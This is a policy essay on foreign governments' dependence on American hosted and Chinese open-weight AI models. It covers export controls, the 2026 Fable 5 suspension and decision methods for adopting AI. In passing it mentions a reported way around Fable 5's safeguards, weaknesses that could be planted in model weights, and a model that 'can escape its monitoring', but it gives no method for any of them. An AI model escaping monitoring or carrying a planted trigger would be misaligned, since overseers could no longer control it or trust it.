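The danger with the most new evidence in 2026 is that China will stop supplying its best models. In July, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Ten days later, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi immediately went on to demand that AI remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control, though some people took Xi's remark as a decision to keep publishing models.

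On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. The largest Chinese models had used about a fifth of that.
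- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure, which could be overall ability, safety or even how many people use it.

The third test could cover almost any successful model, but each kind of access is treated more leniently than the list suggests. The table combines the ministry's answers in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) and Yicai's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026).

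| How a foreigner would get a controlled model | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's app, website or programming interface | Nothing |
| By using weights that are already public | Nothing |
| By downloading weights the developer newly publishes | A licence, granted more or less automatically |
| On the Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | A licence, which may be automatic |
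| On the foreign customer's own machines, by private arrangement | An ordinary licence |

Hosted access is the least restricted way to use Chinese models, but it lets the developer see the customer's data and cut off service at any time. If officials stopped granting the automatic licences, foreigners would lose the safer option of running the models themselves and be left with hosted access. A company that wanted to start charging for its work would choose roughly the same arrangement.

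The consultation ended on 15 November, and the rules were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). A requirement that exporters register any transfer of the listed technologies took effect at once, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says it is unsettled which activities count. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing can shut off the supply rather than a decision to do so. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for published weights gives companies a reason to release large models before any rule becomes final.

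Companies have already begun to change what they publish. On 3 August Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November it unveiled its next flagship model without releasing its weights. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models. Removing those abilities is a sensible precaution that would make the models safer to publish. Alibaba's decision matters more to users, because Qwen is the model family developers adapt most, and a company can withhold weights for commercial reasons whatever its government wants.

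If Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the harm would build slowly, because users would keep the models they had. If the best open-weight model is four months behind the frontier today and nothing better appeared for a year, its users would then be about 16 months behind. That gap would hardly matter for translating hotel reviews, but it could be disastrous for a bank trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do. The bank would have to buy an American model or wait for someone else to publish a good one.

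In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) expects dependence to come less from the model weights than from what Chinese companies sell alongside them, such as cloud services. Countries with little computing power of their own are the most exposed. American companies have so far avoided this dependence by running Chinese weights on American clouds.

### What a ban would achieve

Companies that use the models respond that they can do so without trusting them. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model reads, writes or proposes as untrusted. It also checks that downloaded files have not changed and accepts only formats that cannot carry hidden programs. These are good precautions, but the file checks would not find a trigger that the developer had trained into the weights. Treating outputs as untrusted would help more, provided that staff keep doing so after months of the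 model being right.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate the July break-in after the safeguards on American commercial models blocked the work. Uren used the case in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) to argue against an outright ban.

Garbarino and Moolenaar propose limits on Chinese models rather than a general ban. Their 12 recommendations include keeping the models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want products to list the AI models they contain. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that a wider ban might fail in court because publishing weights may count as speech under the First Amendment.

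The list of ingredients is probably the most useful of these ideas. It would help a company replace a model quickly for any reason, including a flaw in an American model, and it would cost little. There is also a good case for keeping Chinese models away from power stations, because a planted weakness there could do enormous damage and the operator might never find it. There is much less reason to stop a contractor from using Qwen to sort invoices on its own machines.

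Some of the harm the chairmen describe would continue under any rule about what Americans may use, because attackers can use Chinese models against organisations that don't use Chinese AI themselves. In the autumn, several of South Korea's largest banks were hacked within days of each other. According to press reports the chairmen cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The chairmen also report that an American developer found in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. They say anyone can strip out such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. An American open-weight model of the same ability would give attackers the same help.

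That complicates the chairmen's most ambitious proposal, a national programme to build American open-weight models. It would combine public computing power, government orders and a legal way for developers to distil the best American models. Uren likes the idea because the existing open models from Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines are not as good as the Chinese ones. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate it because it would legalise in America the distillation they accuse Chinese companies of. If the programme worked, companies could stop using Kimi without paying much more, and the government would have to decide how capable of hacking a model could be and still be released for anyone to download.

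## What dependence on American models involves

The US government has already cut foreigners off from its companies' best models, a step Chinese officials are only considering. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He ordered it not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a government licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

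The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick sends the order, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets selected partners use Mythos 5; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to approved organisations only |
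| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### Two accounts of the danger

The order came after Amazon researchers reported finding a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping hackers. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick pointed to the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. He did not mention the Amazon report.

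David Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the order was a last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness narrow and said the company had seen no written evidence of a serious one. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws.

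If Anthropic's tests are right, the order kept allies from using Fable 5 but did not deny China's spies the ability described in the report. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion because it was preparing to sell shares. But the government's explanation is thin. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said CAISI, the department's testing office, handled such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

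Anthropic got its models back by adding a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for its research. The cut-off ended after 19 days, but it left Washington with more influence over later releases.

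### An export without a shipment

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published rule or a chance to comment. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

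Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Canadians and Japanese.

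It is also unclear whether anyone exported anything. A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

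Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds unconvincing the government's possible reply that a foreign laboratory can distil a model by questioning it often enough. Export rules let foreigners in the United States receive a program in the form a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers probably shouldn't count as an export just because someone could use them to distil the model. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought the legal framework plausible on its face, at least for model weights and perhaps for dangerous outputs, but doubted that all remote use counts as an export.

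Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order. According to TechSpot, the company said each day without Fable 5 was making it less able to survive. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the request much less urgent.

The department claimed a similar power over chips in its November rule on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule can apply even to chips already installed in a foreign data centre, so countries that own American chips can face new limits on whom they serve. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to say that renting out computing power was outside its export rules. The new rule also requires licences to send certain advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and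 Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### OpenAI's turn

In late June the White House asked rather than ordered OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began with around 20 organisations, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making this arrangement permanent because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others.

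The Commerce Department approved a wider release after more testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. The delay lasted about two weeks, and nobody lost a tool they were already using. Foreign customers may see more such delays than bans. A request needs no legal authority, and a company that agrees to one leaves its customers with little to challenge in court. The process is formally voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

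### What foreign users lost

Most foreign users of Fable 5 lost little, because they had had access for only three days, did not yet depend on it, and could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some businesses' software may still have failed unexpectedly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to check for software that adopts the newest model automatically, since it could fail even if no one had chosen Fable 5.

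Organisations that had been promised Mythos had more at stake, because they wanted it to find flaws in their own systems. Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency joined Anthropic's programme on 2 June. They lost access about ten days later, before they had used the model, according to Herald Business. Like customers in India, they had to wait longer for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, because the government at first approved only certain American organisations.

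European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" in a post (quoted in The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said his country's own technology was "more important than ever" (Bloomingbit).

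Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, was more troubled by the release than by the suspension. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she said that even three days of global availability might have increased the danger to banks. She wanted Washington to explain itself and to treat Japan as well as any other country. Her response is a useful corrective to the European one because it shows that a government can want American officials to hold back a dangerous model and still resent learning about it afterwards.

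France acted fastest. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced on 16 June that the civil service would get a tool based on models from the French company Mistral. "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners," he said, according to Bergen and Nussbaum in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*. He added that France's domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French company to replace the American software firm Palantir. Palantir replied that its contract, renewed for several years in late 2025, was still fully in force, which suggests the replacement was not yet complete.

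The French AI and Digital Council, an official adviser to the government, warns in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that keeping data and computers in France would not stop Washington from cutting off an American service, though it might help in negotiations.

Suppliers outside the US saw an opportunity. According to Lawfare, the Canadian developer Cohere reported a "huge" number of enquiries, and Japan's Sakana advertised a model free of export-control risk. This is weak evidence that customers switched suppliers. But the order hurt the US government's campaign to sell American AI abroad, as Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*.

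### The prosecutor's email

Europeans had worried about an American "kill switch" since the previous year. In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. That May, court staff said Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, Quell (2025) reports in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

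heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court. Techzine notes that he was talking about the court as a whole. Microsoft said it had stayed in touch with the court over the "disconnecting" of Khan's own account, but who disconnected it remained in dispute. Either way, Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, lost his work email after a foreign president sanctioned him, while his colleagues kept theirs.

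That October, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Smith had already tried to reassure Europeans about a wider cut-off. If Microsoft fought an order to suspend European services and lost, he said, European partners could use copies of its code stored in Switzerland, according to Fortune. Those copies would help them keep office software running but would not replace a model whose weights belong to another company.

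Companies also cut customers off for their own reasons. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services used by Israel's defence ministry, after a review supported parts of a *Guardian* investigation into how the ministry used them (Microsoft, 2025). A foreign customer of an American provider therefore has to consider the company's policies as well as the US government's.

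### Data held abroad

In 2013 American investigators in a drugs case demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Congress settled it in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which lets investigators demand data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is stored. They generally need a judge's warrant to read the content of messages. Intelligence agencies have had a broader power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has let them collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each person.

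Microsoft has promised in its contracts to challenge demands for the data of European governments and businesses "where we have a legal basis for doing so", according to Kroet (2025). It may have no legal basis for challenging a valid warrant. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had not happened so far.

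Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them with keys the provider never sees. This doesn't work with an ordinary hosted model, which needs the unencrypted question to answer it. Safety measures can also expose more data. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, so the authorities can demand 30 days of data.

### Whose values the models carry

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. The order applies only to federal purchases and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold privately. But a developer that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for all customers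 than to maintain two versions. A customer in Brussels would then get the changed model too, probably without knowing it. Nobody appears to have measured whether this has happened.

Politicians have also applied pressure outside procurement. That same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure its "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The conditions in his letter were less ominous than that word sounds to a foreigner. They concerned security, reports of malicious activity and procedures for future releases, according to 9to5Mac.

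Evidence of cultural bias is stronger than evidence of government control. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five OpenAI models questions from international values surveys and compared the answers with those of people in more than 100 countries. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country, the match improved for most countries but not all. Such biases can arise from the training text and the developer's choices without a government order.

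American users see a political slant as well. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On most of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought the models leaned left. The study measured perceptions, so it can't establish which answers were biased, but it suggests that the government's complaint had some basis. Even so, an official test of neutrality could easily replace one slant with another.

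Elon Musk's company xAI has shown how quickly a provider can change a hosted model's politics. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. In July, after another change, Grok praised Hitler. Users could not prevent either change. Both were crude enough that people noticed within hours, but a slight change in how a model describes a trade dispute might go unnoticed for months.

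On present evidence, Chinese models are more politically restricted than American ones. But Pan and Xu asked only about Chinese politics. A fair comparison would also need questions that embarrass the US government, repeated after each change of government.

### The two dependences compared

The table compares using the strongest American models through their providers with running downloaded copies of the strongest Chinese models on the user's own machines, which is the usual way of using each.

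| Foreign government's power | Hosted American models | Downloaded Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Cut access | Used in June 2026 | None over existing copies; proposed licences for new weights |
| Read data | Can demand what the provider holds | None if the user blocks outgoing traffic |
| Shape answers | Political conditions on federal purchases; effect abroad unmeasured | State censorship, which tests find in the weights |
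| Plant weaknesses | No publicly known case | No publicly known case |
| Main protection for the user | Courts, Congress, the press and contracts | Possession of the copy |

The American protections had some effect in June. Bloomberg published Lutnick's secret letter within four days. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him 12 questions about his evidence and legal authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer sued, and Kessler had to defend the order at a public hearing. In an earlier dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge found that the government had probably retaliated illegally against the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*.

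Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so Alibaba would be very unlikely to sue the government over an export order. A Chinese newspaper would also be very unlikely to publish the text of a secret order. But Beijing's export proposal compares well with Lutnick's letter on procedure. The Chinese ministries published a draft and allowed about a month for comments, whereas Lutnick acted in secret, with immediate effect and without the review by other departments that licence applications normally get.

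American legal protections also work best for Americans. The company that sued over Fable 5 was Californian. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. A contract may entitle a foreign customer to a refund or advance notice, but it cannot require Anthropic to defy the Commerce Department.

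Courts and a free press have not always prevented secret sabotage. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. They rigged many of the machines so they could read the messages. Journalists published the full story in 2020. A foreign government therefore has reason to test American models for planted weaknesses too, even if it thinks China is more likely to order them.

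Much of the contrast between American and Chinese models comes from whether companies host them or release them for download. People who use DeepSeek's app are as exposed as they would be with a hosted American model, and are less likely to get help from a court or a newspaper. A downloaded copy of Google's Gemma is as safe from a cut-off as a downloaded Chinese model, but the strongest downloadable models are still Chinese.

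## How a government can weigh haste, delay and dependence

A ministry that wants to use AI has to guess how likely a cut-off or a planted weakness is, and how much good or harm the system will do. It will know more in a few years, but it has to decide before then whether to buy one.

### Evidence that goes out of date

What Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma is worse than an ordinary shortage of information, because evidence about AI goes out of date while officials collect it. Their own report, released in February 2026 and based on work published before December 2025, found that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the end of the year, agents were often finishing tasks that take a person a day or more.

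The report also said that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, meaning that they operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face break-in five months later, in July, fell short of that definition, but an official who had taken the report's statement as a reason to ignore the subject for a year would have been unprepared for it.

More testing is of limited help because a model's results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Meanwhile, according to the Institute for Progress, the length of programming task that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, if a law takes two years to draft and pass, AI will be able to handle tasks about eleven times as long when the law comes into force as when drafting began.

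### Three ways to decide

Bostrom and Jones use the *expected value* method. Officials multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. But there is almost no record from which to estimate the probability of events such as a cut-off.

*Precaution* means avoiding anything that might do serious harm until someone shows that it is safe, but waiting can also do serious harm. If a hospital system might leak patients' records, and going without it might leave cancers undiagnosed, strict precaution rules out both buying the system and not buying it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long made this objection. Officials can get a usable answer by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but they then give a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one.

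*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, does not require probabilities. An option's regret is how much less it yields than the best option on the list would have yielded in the same circumstances. Officials find the largest regret each option could bring and choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The method's weakness is that adding or removing an option can change the choice between two others.

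### A health ministry with nine options

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI system to help hospitals with records, appointments and referrals. All the numbers here are invented. In use everywhere, an American hosted model would bring benefits worth €100 million a year, a Chinese open-weight model on the ministry's own machines €80 million, and a weaker domestic model €50 million. The ministry plans three years ahead and can go at three speeds:

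- Full adoption now brings three years of benefits.
- A year's wait brings two.
- A pilot covers a tenth of the hospitals in the first year and costs €10 million to run. Staff learn from it, so full use in the next two years brings 10% more.

At most one of two failures occurs, halfway through the first year. Officials put the chance that Washington permanently cuts off the American model at 10%, and the chance that someone discovers a serious hidden flaw in the Chinese model at 5%. If every hospital is using the affected model, the ministry's net loss for that year is €300 million after a cut-off or €400 million after a flaw. If only a pilot is using it, the loss is a tenth as large. With either full adoption or a pilot, a ministry that had chosen the affected model uses the domestic one for the remaining two years.

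| Option (figures in € million over three years) | Nothing goes wrong | American cut-off | Chinese flaw | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, now | 300 | −200 | 300 | 250 | 440 |
| American, pilot | 220 | 70 | 220 | 205 | 170 |
| American, wait | 200 | 100 | 200 | 190 | 140 |
| Chinese, now | 240 | 240 | −300 | 213 | 600 |
| Chinese, pilot | 174 | 174 | 60 | 168 | 240 |
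| Chinese, wait | 160 | 160 | 100 | 157 | 200 |
| Domestic, now | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Domestic, pilot | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 195 |
| Domestic, wait | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Adopting the American model now has an expected value of 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × (−200), or €250 million. The largest regret from this choice comes after a cut-off, when the ministry loses €200 million but could have gained €240 million with the Chinese model.

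The three methods lead to different choices. Under expected value, the ministry adopts the American model everywhere at once. Under minimax regret, it waits a year and then adopts that model. If it looks only at worst outcomes, it adopts the domestic model now, which yields €150 million whatever happens.

Striking the Chinese model off the list would lead a ministry that minimises regret to run an American pilot instead of waiting. Without the Chinese model, the best available result after a cut-off falls from €240 million to €150 million. The largest regret from the pilot then falls from €170 million to €80 million, while the largest regret from waiting falls only from €140 million to €100 million. The ministry's choice changes even though neither option has changed and none of these methods would have selected the Chinese model. Another statistician, Herman Chernoff, criticised minimising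 regret on these grounds in 1954.

### The probability at which the answer changes

Expected value is useful even when probabilities are uncertain, because officials can calculate how wrong their estimates would have to be to change the decision. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off, adopting the American model now is worth 300 − 500*p*. The Chinese model is worth 213 if the chance of a flaw is 5%. The two are equal when *p* is 17.4%, and above that the ministry should run the Chinese model everywhere.

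A ministry that refuses to use a Chinese model at all would go through more stages:

| Chance of a cut-off | Best option by expected value |
|---|---|
| Below 23% | American model everywhere now |
| 23% to 40% | American pilot |
| 40% to 50% | Wait a year, then the American model |
| Above 50% | Domestic model everywhere now |

So the officials need only judge whether the probability is above or below about 17%. Even that is hard. One American export order against hosted models in the four years since ChatGPT's launch suggests a chance of 25% a year, but that order lasted 19 days and left older models running. If the cut-off in the example also lasted 19 days and cost €30 million in disruption, the American model would still yield about €265 million over three years, more than any alternative, even if the cut-off were certain. The ministry should therefore put at least as much effort into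 estimating how long a cut-off might last as into estimating how likely it is.

### When a pilot beats both extremes

Pilots are a popular compromise between adopting AI now and waiting, but often a poor one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) works out when a pilot is better than either. In its model, an organisation's yearly gain is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the best AI model it can use. Skill starts at 0.8 and quality at 1, and installing a system costs 2.

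An organisation that installs now starts earning at once, but it benefits from only a share of later improvements in AI, depending on how easily it can replace the model inside its system. If it waits, it can see how good next year's models are before paying. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises the organisation's skill from 0.8 to 1.2. Installing next year costs 2 and breaks even when skill multiplied by model quality equals that cost, so the pilot lowers the quality needed from 2.5 to 1.67.

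| Expected quality next year | Share of improvement captured | Install now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

A pilot is the best option when it costs less than the value of next year's choice with the added skill, minus the value of the better alternative. In the second row, that limit is 0.223, so the pilot would still be the best option at nearly twice its cost. In the third row, installing now would be better even if the pilot were free.

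Faster progress can be a reason to commit later. Installing now is best if the system captures at least 48% of later improvement when expected quality is 1.8, but at least 73% when expected quality is 2.4. The threshold rises because a ministry with trained staff and no old system to replace gains so much from the better models.

Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and he chose the numbers to illustrate the theory. His ministry example also assumes that the pilot is certain to teach staff something. If they learned nothing that carried over to full use, waiting would be at least as good as the pilot, however likely a cut-off was. Tewari therefore recommends using pilots to answer questions that will still matter after the model changes, such as how to measure the quality of its work and which cases need a person's judgement. He also wants organisations to decide beforehand which results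 would lead them to adopt or abandon the system. Otherwise a pilot can run for years because nobody wants to end it.

His pilot also does not reveal whether the technology is dangerous, only how to use it. Staff in a tenth of a country's hospitals could use a sabotaged model for a year without noticing anything wrong.

### Promises that depend on what happens

Legislators who disagree about how dangerous AI will become may still agree on what to do if a particular danger appears. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a specified step if a specified event occurs. For example, a company might promise to stop using a model for AI research once tests show that it can escape its monitoring.

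To pace AI, the Institute for Progress proposes that the US government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or helping society cope with them. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

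The proposal has a commercial advantage over Gan's plan. A company that slows its riskiest research has more computing power to sell, whereas under Gan's plan customers would get nothing for up to 30 months. The proposal could also spread the benefits of existing models sooner. But cheaper and more plentiful American services would probably make foreign hospitals and ministries more dependent on them.

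The institute does not think the time for such a step has come. The evidence it had was mixed: Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic has since made the threshold look closer. In Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the institute's staff say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. For now they want only measures that meet five criteria:

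- They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- They cost little, or do clear good, even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely.
- They do not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They do not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

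The third criterion resembles minimax regret, since it is based on how much a government would regret its caution if its worries proved unfounded. The fourth is the hardest to meet in a rule that binds only American companies, so the institute also wants to develop ways of checking how other countries' chips are being used. The institute says barely 50 people worldwide work on that.

An if-then commitment depends on a reliable test of whether its condition has been met. A company may define the condition so narrowly that it is never met, and because of the evaluation gap, a model can cross a threshold without its tests showing it. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI, the US government's testing office, to write the guidelines, with thresholds, required levels of human oversight and a plan for moving resources without bankrupting the companies. It wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least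 $84 million a year. That is little compared with the cost of a frontier cluster, and without something like it the government would have to take the companies' word that no threshold had been crossed.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can apply the same idea to release by giving a model to a few users, then to more, with a check between stages. Anthropic did this with Mythos and OpenAI with Astra. A stage is useful only while outsiders cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by around eight months, and it expected Chinese organisations to have widely usable models of Mythos's ability by the end of 2026. It also estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months, so a defender who spends the first stage waiting for a contract loses most of the advantage of early access.

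Nobody can recall published weights, so publishing them should be the last stage of a release, after the developer has watched people use a hosted version. Governments outside the United States have difficulty getting access in the earlier stages. South Korean and Indian organisations waited for Mythos 5 while American ones used it. A foreign government could negotiate early access for its hospitals and power companies before a model exists, while it still has something to offer, such as test data or a large contract.

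### Paying to be able to leave

A ministry can make its choice of AI system less consequential by requiring portable data and regular switching tests in its contracts. Tewari expects such procurement rules to help because they raise the share of later improvements that a system can capture. Subsidising AI doesn't raise that share, and subsidies won't help much if hospitals lack the skill to use AI.

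By the ministry's figures, a tested backup can turn the loss from a cut-off into a gain. Suppose the ministry adopts the American model everywhere and spends €8 million a year on keeping the domestic model ready. If it is cut off halfway through the first year, it gains €50 million from the American model and €25 million from the domestic one that year, and loses €30 million to disruption. Two more years of the domestic model add €100 million, and the backup costs €24 million over the three years. The total is a gain of €121 million, compared with a loss of €200 million without the backup. If nothing goes wrong, the ministry gains €276 million.

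With a 10% chance of a cut-off, the backup option has an expected value of about €260 million and a largest regret of €119 million, both better than for any option in the original table. The backup is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above 7%, and the Chinese model becomes the better choice only if that chance reaches 41%. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 30% could therefore still agree to buy the backup.

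The calculation assumes that the switch works. If the tests show that it doesn't, the ministry has no backup and should go back to the first table.

### Spending on defences

Some spending is useful however fast AI develops and whoever supplies it. Bengio and colleagues expect safeguards to fail sometimes, so they also discuss ways to help society absorb the damage, such as stronger critical infrastructure. The Institute for Progress says that with better defences, AI can become more dangerous before slowing down is necessary. It thinks the US government need not have restricted Mythos if defenders had been able to repair flaws quickly.

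One of its proposals, Operation Patchlight, would give defenders of critical infrastructure free computing power and AI security tools for a three-year effort to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software. Another would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Any country that uses the software would benefit, even if it did not pay for the work.

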